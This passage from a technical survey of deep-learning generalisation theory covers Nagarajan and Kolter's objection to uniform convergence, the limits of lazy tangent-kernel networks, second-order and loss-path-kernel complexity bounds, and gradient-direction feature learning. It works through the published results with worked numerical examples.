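Measuring distance from a better centre than W(0) does not remove the growth with n. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, and the distance between the trained networks also grew.

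### The objection to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a better norm may not be enough. They consider the smallest class that a uniform convergence bound could use, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples. In their examples, every classifier in this class has small test error, yet the uniform convergence bound is close to 1.

Their provable example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2y·s, where y is the label and s is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and each noise coordinate is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 32/D. Training starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1. The signal weights become 2n·s, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

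On a new input, the signal part contributes 4 in the direction of the correct label. The noise part contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 32√(n/D), which is 1 if D is about 1,000n, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise part contributes a further 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain that input's own noise vector.

Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels. The noise part contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. But the normal distribution is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for all classifiers. If δ is at most ¼, it holds on both some sample and that sample's reversed version. The classifier trained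 on the original has a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed sample, so the bound must be close to 1.

The ReLU example is an experiment in which the two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two-layer networks with 100,000 neurons on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and the test error fell roughly as n^{−0.5}. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which again gives a sample as likely as the original. The networks misclassified all of these points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training points.

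The argument covers Rademacher bounds, because Rademacher complexity limits the gap between training and population loss in both directions. However, the linear example is also hard for margin bounds. Its inputs have length about 5.7, so after scaling them to length 1 the signal gives a margin of about 0.35/√n, and the rate 1/(γ²n) is about 8 for every n. The distribution also changes with n, since the signal shrinks and D must grow faster than n, so the theorem doesn't show that uniform convergence fails for a fixed distribution as the data grow.

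### Replies

The objection is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability requires success on every distribution, while the objection concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

Magen and Shamir give an example where learning succeeds on every distribution without uniform convergence. They study linear maps x → Wx, with W within a distance B of W(0), followed by a convex loss with slope at most 1. SGD reaches a loss within B/√n of the best map's loss at any dimension. But if the output dimension is exponential in n, the class can fit every pattern of labels on n points with a fixed margin, even when W(0) is small. This does not contradict the classical theorem that learnability implies uniform convergence, because that theorem is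 about ordinary classification, and here the labels enter through a general loss.

Nagarajan and Kolter note two limits of their result. It does not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. It also concerns two-sided bounds on the gap between training and test error, whereas a guarantee on test error only needs to show that test error is not far above training error. They add that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided, and that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which compare a distribution over networks with one fixed in advance, fail in the same way.

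Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, took the one-sided approach to a noisy linear regression problem. They confirmed that two-sided bounds cannot explain why the exact fit with the smallest norm predicts well there, but a uniform bound over only the predictors that fit the sample exactly can. The same restriction removes the damaging pairs in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because a classifier that gets every reversed input wrong does not fit the reversed sample.

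Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate and separately bound the difference in risk between the surrogate and the trained classifier. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives such a surrogate. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this step and objected that a bound for the simplified classifier does not fully explain the original. This approach also needs an argument about the data, showing that the noise weights hardly affect the output on new inputs.

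The objection applies to the approach of Lei and Xie, but not to the stability proofs of Taheri and Thrampoulidis or the one-pass SGD proof of Cao and Gu, which do not use uniform convergence. Lei and Xie's experiments varied the width at a fixed number of examples and could stop with up to 10 per cent of the training images misclassified. Nagarajan and Kolter varied the number of examples and trained until 99 per cent of them had a large margin. The values below 1 therefore do not show whether the path-norm bound falls as fast as the test error when the training set grows.

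## What fixed gradient features cannot learn

A lazy network can only combine gradient features fixed by its random initial weights, so these features don't depend on the labels. Several theorems identify targets for which a network that adapts its features needs far fewer examples or neurons than a lazy one. Experiments have also compared real image classifiers with their linearised copies.

### Approximating a single neuron

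Even a linear target requires many random features. Let the target be w*·x, where w* has length 1 and x is a standard normal input in d dimensions, and let the features be r linear functions w_i·x with random directions w_i. The best fit projects w* onto the span of the w_i, which on average misses a share 1 − r/d of its squared length. Yehudai and Shamir prove that with d/2 features or fewer, the squared error is at least ¼, except with a probability that is exponentially small in d. Gradient descent on a trainable w finds the target easily.

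Approximating a single ReLU neuron with fixed features can require exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. The target is max(w*·x + b*, 0), where w* has length d³ and |b*| is at most about 6d⁴. If r fixed features with coefficients u_i approximate it to a squared error of 1/50, then r·max|u_i| is at least e^{cd}/(200d⁴) for some constant c > 0. This bound holds for any features chosen without knowledge of the target, including gradient features and kernels, as long as the features are not exponentially large.

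1. Add up about 6d² ReLU functions with different thresholds to form a zigzag ψ, which swings between −1 and 1 with period 4. If w has length d, then w·x has standard deviation d, so ψ(w·x) oscillates many times over the typical range of inputs. Its mean square is at least 1/6.
2. Zigzags in different random directions are almost uncorrelated with each other, so no fixed function can correlate with many of them. For a function with mean square 1, the squared correlation with ψ(w·x), averaged over the direction of w, is at most 20e^{−cd}.
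3. The correlation of a feature combination with a typical zigzag is therefore at most Σ|u_i| times an exponentially small number. Unless the coefficients or their number are exponentially large, the squared error is close to 1/6 or more.
4. If the features could approximate every ReLU function in the zigzag closely, the sum of these approximations would approximate the zigzag. They must therefore fail on at least one ReLU neuron. Because about 6d² errors add up, this argument only rules out errors of order 1/d² per neuron. Multiplying the target by d² turns this into a constant error and gives the weight norm d³.

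The triangle inequality in the last step gives a squared error of about 1/900 instead of the published 1/50, but this does not affect the exponential.

The second step also applies to the linearised class F_B. For standard normal inputs, the mean squares of all md gradient features of f_W sum to d/2. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving the weights adds at most about B√(10d)·e^{−cd/2} to the correlation with a typical zigzag, and the initial function adds a similarly small amount. This bound does not depend on the width, so extra neurons do not help. To correlate substantially with a typical zigzag, the distance B must grow exponentially with d, and a complexity bound proportional to B/√n is then small only with exponentially many examples.

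The theorem rules out only very accurate approximations. A neuron with weights of length d³ has a mean square of order d⁶, unless its bias keeps it off for almost all inputs, so an error of 1/50 is a fraction of order 1/d⁶ of the mean square. The comparison with networks also has a small gap. Gradient methods provably learn a single ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs, but Yehudai and Shamir note that the existing proofs usually omit the bias, while their hard target includes one. They do not think the bias is a real obstacle.

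### Polynomial targets in high dimension

If an error of a few per cent is acceptable, the limits on fixed features are polynomial in d instead of exponential. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, 2019) study inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, as d grows. Suppose the width m lies between d^{ℓ+δ} and d^{ℓ+1−δ}, for a whole number ℓ and a small δ > 0. Even with unlimited data, the best linearised network can then fit only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ + 1 can express. It does fit that part for suitable activation functions, but these exclude ReLU without a bias, which lacks the odd powers above the first.

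When width is unlimited, the number of examples limits what a kernel method can learn. With n ≤ d^{ℓ+1−δ} examples, it can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. This holds for every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, including the infinite-width tangent kernel of fully connected networks of any depth. The result holds for each individual target, not only for the worst case.

For a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, in the limit of large d, the best linear approximation leaves 27 per cent of the variance unexplained and the best quadratic approximation leaves 3.3 per cent. The neuron's expansion has no cubic term, so no such kernel can get below 3.3 per cent with far fewer than d⁴ examples, which is 100 million when d = 100.

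For linear functions and even powers, these lower bounds on the number of examples have the same exponent as the upper bounds for the linearised class. With inputs of length 1, β·x is typically of size ‖β‖/√d, so (β·x)^p has a typical size of 1 only if ‖β‖ is about √d. By the earlier power series, the weights must then move a distance of order d^{p/2}, and a test bound proportional to this distance over √n needs n of order d^p.

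Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns a single-neuron target from about d log d examples, with an error of order (d log d)/n. The proof places technical conditions on the activation function and assumes that the learner, like the target, is a single neuron, so it does not show that a wide network f_W finds the same solution.

In a simulation with a shifted ReLU and d = 30 or 50, the linearised network did no better on a cubic target than always predicting zero. Ordinary networks did much better, but Ghorbani and colleagues chose their first-layer weights using knowledge of the target, so the simulation doesn't show that training would find such networks.

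The assumption that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere is strong, and images do not satisfy it. If the data lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension, that dimension might replace d in these limits, a possibility that Ghorbani and colleagues left for later work.

### Targets that depend on few directions

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves the lower bound of about d² examples for tangent-kernel classifiers on the noisy 2-XOR data. With n ≤ d² examples, the error rate stays above a constant for every function that the kernel can build from the training examples, whatever the relative scale of the two layers.

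A network needs only four neurons, because the label is |x_1| − |x_2|, up to scale, and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU functions. The size of their weights does not depend on the 2^{d−2} combinations of the other coordinates. Wei and colleagues prove that the network with the smallest logistic loss plus a very weak penalty on the squared weights has an error of at most order √(d/n), so on the order of d examples are enough. The tangent kernel spreads its weight over random features, nearly all of which respond mostly to the noise coordinates.

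The result concerns the global minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent on a finite ReLU network may not find. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy version of gradient descent finds the minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks with differentiable neurons. The penalty pulls the weights away from their initial values and so breaks the equivalence with a kernel. Without it, a network may behave like the kernel method. The small networks that Li and colleagues trained on these data had errors proportional to d²/n, the rate for fixed features.

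*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) gives a case in which stochastic gradient descent provably reaches the best network. The inputs are normally distributed, the activation function is σ(z) = z², and the target is a quadratic function xᵀAx plus a constant, where A has no negative eigenvalues. The linearised network can only use products in which at least one factor lies in the space spanned by its initial weight vectors. If the target depends on a single direction and the network has d/2 neurons, that space contains about half of the squared length of the direction. The error is proportional to the square of the missing fraction, so the linearised network misses about a quarter of the target's variance, even with unlimited data.

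The fully trained network instead turns its neurons towards the most important directions of A and fits this target exactly. The proof assumes that training uses each example once and that the step size goes to zero. With at least d neurons, the initial weights span the whole space and both models reach zero error, so the advantage disappears in the very wide networks that the lazy theory describes. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the advantage to persist at larger widths for higher-degree polynomials.

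### Accuracy of linearised image classifiers

In 2019, Chizat and colleagues tested the linear description on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the output of a VGG-11 network, a standard convolutional classifier, by a factor α between 1 and 10 million. As α grew, fewer ReLU neurons changed their activation pattern during training, and accuracy fell to a plateau. They then widened two architectures and trained each normally and at the largest α, where no activation patterns changed.

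| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks had almost no gap between training and test accuracy, while the standard ones had a gap of 8 to 10 points. The linearised networks did badly because they did not fit the training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a kernel matrix with very unequal eigenvalues. The experiment therefore does not separate the limits of the class from the effects of slow optimisation. A better-designed kernel does much better. Chizat and colleagues quote 77.4 per cent from a 2019 paper by Arora and colleagues, who computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Other methods with fixed features,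 not derived from tangent kernels, reached 82 to 84 per cent.

A single accuracy figure depends on the amount of data and on tuning. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The network and its kernels shared the same scaling and optimiser, so that they would coincide at infinite width. They fitted the test error to a power n^{−β} and found

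- β = 0.307 for the network,
- β = 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel,
- β = 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network at initialisation.

With 16 times as much data, these exponents reduce the error by factors of 2.3, 1.8 and 1.7. The network kept its lead when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, learning rate or batch size. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. Very wide networks approached the kernel only when the number of examples was small and fixed, and their accuracy then fell. Vyas and colleagues conclude that practical networks are far from the lazy regime because they have many more training examples than units of width.

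*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the last hidden layer of highly overparameterised ReLU networks still moves a lot, and argues that the split between "lazy" and "feature learning" networks is too simple. Architecture also affects whether networks approach their kernels. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026), two-layer ReLU networks came steadily closer to their kernels as the width grew to 4,096. Networks with a simplified form of attention, the core operation in transformers, did not, and on CIFAR-10 they moved further away. The paper's theory puts the width these networks would need above 10²⁴ for MNIST and 10²⁹ for CIFAR-10. Experiments at width 4,096 cannot test these estimates.

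### What the gap implies for the bounds

The bounds for lazy networks limit the gap between training and test error if the network is wide enough and its weights stay within the distances B and R. A network that leaves this regime does not meet these conditions, so its test error neither confirms nor refutes the bounds. Refuting them would require a lazy network whose gap is larger than the bounds allow, and none of these experiments tested for one.

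The separation theorems are also consistent with the bounds. On noisy 2-XOR data with far fewer than d² examples, Wei and colleagues prove constant error, and the rate d²/n exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. The measurements are, however, evidence against the claim that image classifiers generalise well because they stay close to their linearisation.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

The tangent kernel of a trained network describes that network far better than the kernel at initialisation does. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tracked the kernel of a small convolutional network during training on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The share of the label vector along the top 50 eigenvectors of the kernel matrix grew strongly. The kernel changed mostly along one axis, the target function,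 while its alignments with other functions changed little relative to one another.

Vyas and colleagues confirmed that a kernel extracted from a network trained on n examples, then fitted to the same n examples, has test error close to the network's own. But if the kernel comes from a fixed amount of training, its error falls more slowly than the network's as the data grow. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had scaling exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The kernel also kept improving when the network was trained on more data, up to a million images. Within a single run, the network followed its initial kernel for only about 140 batches, or half a pass over the data, and the kernel then improved steadily for as long as they measured it.

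*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports errors of 2.11 kelvin for a network that predicts a material's critical temperature, 2.24 kelvin for regression with the trained kernel, and 21.7 kelvin for regression with the initial kernel.

The trace bound does not apply to a trained kernel on the data it was trained on, because the labels have shaped its features. One can avoid this by training the kernel on one part of the data and applying the bound to the rest, but the bound then uses fewer examples.

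Adapting the kernel can also reduce test accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 images with the signs of one eigenfunction of a network's initial kernel. The trained kernel fitted these labels much faster than the initial one but had a much lower test accuracy, similar to the network's. The trained kernel had overfitted within a few passes over the data.

### Where the linear description predicts well

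The same experiments show that the initial kernel can predict which tasks are hard. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained several architectures on a series of eigenfunctions with decreasing eigenvalues. Test accuracy fell along the series for both the networks and their linearised copies. A ResNet also took more training steps on the harder tasks, and its weights moved further, as the formula yᵀH⁻¹y predicts for lazy networks. On these tasks, which suit the kernel by construction, the linearised networks were more accurate than the original networks.

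The initial kernel also predicted the order of difficulty in a second family of tasks, where the label depends on which side of a hyperplane the input lies on. A convolutional network learns some hyperplane directions much more easily than others. On these tasks, the real networks were far more accurate than the linearised ones. The kernel therefore predicted relative difficulty in both families, but not whether the real or the linearised networks would be more accurate.

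The linear description is also more accurate when the training set is small. On the two-class CIFAR-10 task, real networks had an advantage mostly with larger training sets. With few examples, the weights did not have to move far to fit the labels, so the linearisation error stayed small. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that a changing kernel helps most when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task.

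The linear description can also predict how much networks' predictions vary between training runs that start from different random weights. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) uses the linearised network to approximate this variation, and the approximation closely matched the variation among retrained networks. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) accepts that the linear theory captures some networks trained with SGD, but emphasises that linearised networks are significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

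### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Linearisation is a natural choice for fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on a new task, because the starting features are already useful. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect a linearisation around trained weights to work well for new targets that resemble the old one. The trained kernel is strongly aligned with such targets, so fitting them should require only small weight changes, which keep the linearisation error small.

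Their lemma gives only half of this argument. For ±1 labels, the squared movement is at least 1/α, where the alignment α is the average of y K(x, x′) y′ over pairs of examples. A high α therefore allows a small movement but does not guarantee one. If even a small part of the target lies along an eigenfunction with a tiny eigenvalue, the movement can be large while α stays high.

The complexity bound (B/n)√(trace H) also holds for pretrained weights if the pretraining data did not include the new examples, because its derivation requires only that the initial weights be independent of the sample, not that they be random. However, the trace is no longer about n/2. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed that the gradient features grow during training, which raises the trace. Since larger features also mean that the weights need to move less, the bound improves only if the kernel becomes better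 aligned with the new task relative to its overall size.

Going from the linearised class to the real network is harder. For ReLU, the earlier proofs use the normal distribution of the initial weights to count the neurons that can switch, but pretrained weights need not follow that distribution. One can instead directly count the neurons that start close to their switching points on the new inputs, which requires no labels.

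## Classes whose gradient features change during training

The trace bound does not cover the tangent kernel of a trained network, because that kernel depends on the training labels. Several papers try to extend the method of gradient features to features that change during training. This requires either a larger class that is still chosen before seeing the data, or an argument that justifies using a data-dependent class.

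### The second-order class

For a smooth activation function, the next term in the Taylor expansion of f_W after the linearised network is

(1/(2√m)) Σ_r a_r σ″(w_r(0)·x) (v_r·x)²,

where v_r is the movement of neuron r. This term is the leading effect of the change in the gradient features. In the lazy regime it is smaller than the linear term by a factor of about √m.

Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, make the quadratic term larger than the linear term. They multiply every v_r by an independent random sign and train on the loss averaged over the signs. Reversing v_r reverses neuron r's contribution to the linear term but leaves the square unchanged, so the linear contributions mostly cancel. Each neuron can then move by about m^{−1/4} instead of m^{−1/2}. In a GELU network of width 10,000 whose neurons each move by 0.2, the quadratic term can change an output by about 0.4,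 while the linear term with random signs changes it by about 0.1. With a million neurons that each move by 0.063, the quadratic change is the same and the linear one falls to 0.03. ReLU is excluded because its second derivative is zero except at the switching point.

The natural limit on the weights is now Q = (Σ_r ‖v_r‖⁴)^{1/4}, which equals 2 in both examples. To bound the complexity, collect the random signs for neuron r in the d × d matrix M_r = Σ_i ε_i σ″(w_r(0)·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ. Neuron r contributes at most ‖v_r‖²‖M_r‖/(2√m), where ‖M_r‖ is the spectral norm, and Cauchy–Schwarz over the neurons gives

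complexity ≤ (Q²/(2n)) × (root mean square of ‖M_r‖ over neurons and signs).

If |σ″| is at most 1, the sum of the squared entries of M_r is at most n on average, because the terms with i ≠ j cancel as they do in the trace bound. The complexity is therefore at most Q²/(2√n), or 0.02 for Q = 2 and 10,000 examples. The linearised class has a complexity of about 0.14 for B = 20, the total distance that the neurons in the narrower network have moved.

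Using the spectral norm of M_r gives a further improvement if the inputs point evenly in all directions. The norm is then only of order √(n/d), up to a logarithm of d, and the complexity falls to order Q²/√(nd). If every neuron moves along a vector β, the quadratic term becomes (β·x)² times a combination of the fixed features σ″(w_r(0)·x). To represent (β·x)^p, these features only have to supply the remaining power p − 2, and Q² is of order ‖β‖^p, like the movement B in the linearised class. The lower complexity therefore reduces the number of examples needed from order d^p to order d^{p−1}, apart from factors that depend on p. On the noisy 2-XOR data, the second-order class needs about d examples where the tangent kernel needs d². The gain disappears if the inputs lie close to a few directions.

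The improvement also depends on the target. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (Nichani, Bai and Lee, 2022) points out that the tangent kernel is already minimax optimal for dense polynomials but needs too many examples for sparse ones. It looks for ways to leave the lazy regime and learn the sum of a low-degree polynomial and a sparse one. *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning* (2020) analyses the quadratic model trained on the outputs of a fixed random network instead of on the raw inputs. For polynomials of degree p ≥ 4 that depend on few directions, this takes about d^{⌈p/2⌉} examples, compared with the best known bound of about d^{p−1} for raw inputs. With p = 4 and d = 100, that is 10,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring logarithms.

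The second-order class depends only on the initial weights, so the standard generalisation theorem applies to it. But the expansion stops at the second-order term, and the σ″ features in that term are still random.

### Training as a sequence of linear steps

Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, follow the features through training instead. Each small step changes the output by an amount that is nearly linear in the current gradient features. Let φ_t(x) be the features at step t and H_t their kernel matrix on the sample. The class consists of all functions

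Σ_t ⟨u_t, φ_t(x)⟩ with ‖u_t‖ ≤ b_t for every step t.

The steps u_t vary independently, so the supremum splits into one supremum per step, and the trace bound applies to each:

complexity ≤ (1/n) Σ_t b_t √(trace H_t).

If the features never change, this is the old trace bound with the path length in place of the distance from start to end. A thousand steps of length 0.1 in random directions end about 3.2 from the start, but the path has length 100. With 10,000 examples and a kernel diagonal of ½, the trace bound is 0.022 using the distance and 0.71 using the path length.

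Baratin and colleagues prove the bound for linear models whose features change according to a sequence of matrices fixed in advance. In a real network, the features at step t depend on the earlier steps and therefore on the labels, so the theorem does not apply. They therefore propose the sum over steps of step length times √(trace H_t) as a heuristic measure of complexity, not as a bound.

The formula still shows why features that align with the task should help. Suppose the ±1 labels lie along a single eigenvector of a fixed kernel matrix, with eigenvalue λ, and let s be this eigenvalue's share of the trace. Fitting the labels takes a movement of √(n/λ) and the trace is λ/s, so the trace bound becomes 1/√(ns), which does not depend on the overall size of the kernel. For 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.1 if s is 1 per cent and 0.014 if it is 50 per cent.

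Baratin and colleagues turned this into a training method for linear models, called SuperNat. After each gradient step, it rescales the features to minimise that step's contribution to the bound. The optimal rule multiplies each singular value of the feature matrix by the size of the current error along its direction, which shrinks the features along directions where little error remains. They tested it on a regression problem with one informative feature, ten noise features and 50 examples. SuperNat almost stopped learning along the noise features and had a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent.

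Networks show a similar stretching without any such rule. In a VGG19 classifier that Baratin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the largest and the average eigenvalues of the tangent kernel grew more than a hundredfold by the time the network fitted every training image. The effective rank, roughly the number of eigenvalues that make up most of the trace, fell early in training to less than 10 per cent of its initial value, and the top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70 per cent of the trace. With half of the labels randomised, the effective rank still fell below 20 per cent of its initial value, but it rose again once the network began to overfit.

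The kernel's alignment with the labels also increased during training. When Baratin and colleagues mixed 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 1,000 randomly labelled ones, the alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. Training thus first produces directions that fit the patterned labels with a small norm, leaving the random labels to be fitted along the remaining directions.

Their complexity measure followed the shape of the generalisation gap as they varied the width of a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST, the share of corrupted labels, and the number of channels in VGG19. Of the measures they compared, only a norm from Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) did as well. These comparisons test how the measure ranks networks, not its numerical value.

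### The loss path kernel

Another approach adds up gradients over the whole of training and gives an exact formula for a network of any width. Let z = (x, y) be an example with loss ℓ(W, z), and let L(W) be the training loss. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move at the rate −(1/n) Σ_i ∇ℓ(W, z_i). By the chain rule, the loss on any example z, seen or unseen, then changes at the rate

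−(1/n) Σ_i ⟨∇ℓ(W, z), ∇ℓ(W, z_i)⟩.

Integrating from time 0 to T gives

ℓ(W(T), z) = ℓ(W(0), z) − (1/n) Σ_i K_T(z, z_i), where K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(W(t), z), ∇ℓ(W(t), z′)⟩ dt.

The trained network's loss is the loss at initialisation plus a linear function of the features of the loss path kernel K_T, with coefficient −1/n for every training example. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) derives related formulas for stochastic training, where momentum adds exponentially decaying contributions from past steps and adaptive optimisers reweight the gradients. It describes training as a sequence of weighted projections onto the span of the current gradient features.

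The squared norm of this function is (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j K_T(z_i, z_j), which equals the integral of ‖∇L‖² over time. Under gradient flow the training loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the squared norm is L(W(0)) − L(W(T)). If losses lie between 0 and 1, the norm never exceeds 1, however hard the labels are to fit, whereas in the lazy regime √(yᵀH⁻¹y) can grow like √n. Hard labels instead increase the trace of the kernel, because they keep the gradients large for longer.

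If K_T were a fixed kernel, the trace bound would apply at once. But K_T depends on the path of the weights and therefore on the training set. Chen, Huang and colleagues dealt with this in a 2023 paper, *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, by taking the class of all loss functions that training could produce from any possible data set. This class is fixed in advance, but the supremum now includes a choice of kernel, and that choice can depend on the random signs. The off-diagonal terms no longer average to zero. With B as the largest norm, the bound becomes

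(B/n) √(largest trace + Σ_{i≠j} Δ(z_i, z_j)),

where Δ(z_i, z_j) is half the range of K_T(z_i, z_j) over all training sets. If a typical entry varies by a constant amount, the sum is of order n² and the bound does not shrink as n grows. Evaluating it also requires a maximum over infinitely many data sets.

### The 2025 bound and its proof

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, replace the maximum with quantities from the actual training run. Their leading term is

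Γ = (2/n) √(L(W(0)) − L(W(T))) √(Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(W(t), z_i)‖² dt).

This is the doubled trace bound for K_T, with the norm under the first square root and the trace under the second. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most Γ + 3√(ln(4n/δ)/(2n)) plus a remainder.

The proof uses algorithmic stability to control how much the kernel can depend on the data.

1. If the loss is Lipschitz and smooth in the weights, replacing one training example changes the weights at time T by order 1/n. For a non-convex loss, the constant grows exponentially with T.
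2. Each kernel entry therefore also changes by order 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, it stays within order 1/√n of its average over training sets.
3. The class contains the losses from all training sets whose kernels have about the same trace on the sample as the actual one. The trained network belongs to this class with high probability.
4. The norm lies between 0 and 1, so the proof covers the n possible limits 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 together. This adds only a logarithm of n.

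The proof in the June 2025 version has a gap. It has to bound the off-diagonal sum Σ_{i≠j} ε_i ε_j K_T(z_i, z_j) after the worst kernel in the class is chosen. For a single fixed kernel, it gets a sum of order n, but the lemma uses order √n. A term of order n is already as large as the trace can be. Applying step 2 to every entry would bound the worst kernel's sum by order n^{3/2}, which gives a complexity of order n^{−1/4}, or 0.1 before constants for 10,000 examples. Step 3 also selects the training sets by comparing them with the actual sample, so the class still depends partly on the data, though it should be fixed. Γ is therefore better supported as a measure of complexity than as the leading term of a proven bound.

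Γ reduces to the known result in the lazy case. For a linearised network with loss ½(f − y)², zero initial output and training to convergence, the integrals have a closed form, and Γ ≤ (1/n) √K_max ‖y‖ √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where K_max is the largest diagonal entry of H. With ReLU and ±1 labels, the right-hand side equals √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)), which is half the leading term in the test bound of Arora and colleagues, although the losses differ.

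Outside the lazy case, the kernel adds up only the gradients that occur during training. Once the network fits an example, that example's gradient is small and adds little more to the trace. Chen, Wang and colleagues show how this can help when the target depends on one direction of the input and the network's neurons all share one trainable direction. Let s be the degree of the first nonconstant term in the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials, and let p be the degree of the whole target. With suitable regularisation, Γ goes to zero once n is well above d^{s/2+2}, whereas kernel methods need about d^p examples. These thresholds are d³ and d⁶ for s = 2 and p = 6, but d³ and d² for s = p = 2. The path kernel therefore gives the better guarantee only when p exceeds s/2 + 2.

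### Numerical tests of Γ

In the main experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer softplus network with 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, using gradient descent for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Γ rose and then levelled off, closely following the measured generalisation gap. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for the same network was 12,557. When they randomised a growing share of the labels, Γ and the gap rose together. Γ also tracked the gap for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 classifiers trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10.

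The plots omit the theorem's confidence term and remainder. For 4,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.12. For a non-convex loss, the remainder is the smaller of two expressions, of order e^{T/2}/n^{3/4} and √(T/n), where T is the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). Here T = 80, so the first expression is enormous. The second is of the same order as the largest value Γ can take. The stability argument also does not cover the ResNets, because they use ReLU, which makes the loss non-smooth in the weights.

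### Weight directions found by early gradients

*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) uses "gradient feature" differently, to mean a direction in the d-dimensional input space. Unlike the derivatives at initialisation, these directions depend on the labels. "Gradient directions" is a clearer name for them here.

For a neuron with weights w and threshold b, the first gradient step under the population loss is proportional to

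G(w, b) = E[ y x · 1(w·x > b) ],

the average of label times input over the inputs that switch the neuron on. A unit vector counts as a gradient direction if a randomly initialised neuron has at least some probability q of producing a G(w, b) that is long enough and points nearly along it. Suppose the data form well-separated clusters, each with its own label. A neuron with a high threshold fires mostly for one cluster, so G points towards or away from the centre of that cluster, and the gradient directions include the centres.

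The comparison class consists of networks with r neurons whose weights all point along gradient directions, with limits on the thresholds and output weights. Let OPT be the smallest population loss in this class. If the trained network is wide enough, then at some step gradient descent reaches a test error of at most OPT plus a term for the imprecision of the directions plus any chosen ε. The part of the imprecision term due to sampling shrinks as n^{−1/4}. The required width is of order r⁴/(qε⁴) if the other limits are treated as constants. For r = 4, q = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is 256 million neurons.

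The directions depend on the labels, so a class built on them would normally violate the requirement that the class be fixed. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing n new examples at every step. In the simplest version, the first layer takes one gradient step and then stays frozen. Its neurons are then fixed features with respect to the later examples, so the ordinary Rademacher bound for the output layer applies. The analysis therefore does not cover training that reuses a single data set.

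Their parity example shows what such directions can achieve. The label is the product of k of the d input coordinates, where k is odd and each of these k coordinates is ±1. The k coordinates are independent random signs in half of the examples, all +1 in a quarter, and all −1 in a quarter. In the last two groups, the label times each relevant coordinate is +1, so averaging the label times the input picks out the relevant coordinates. The first gradient therefore points along their sum, and about 3k ReLU neurons along that one direction, with different thresholds, compute the parity exactly.

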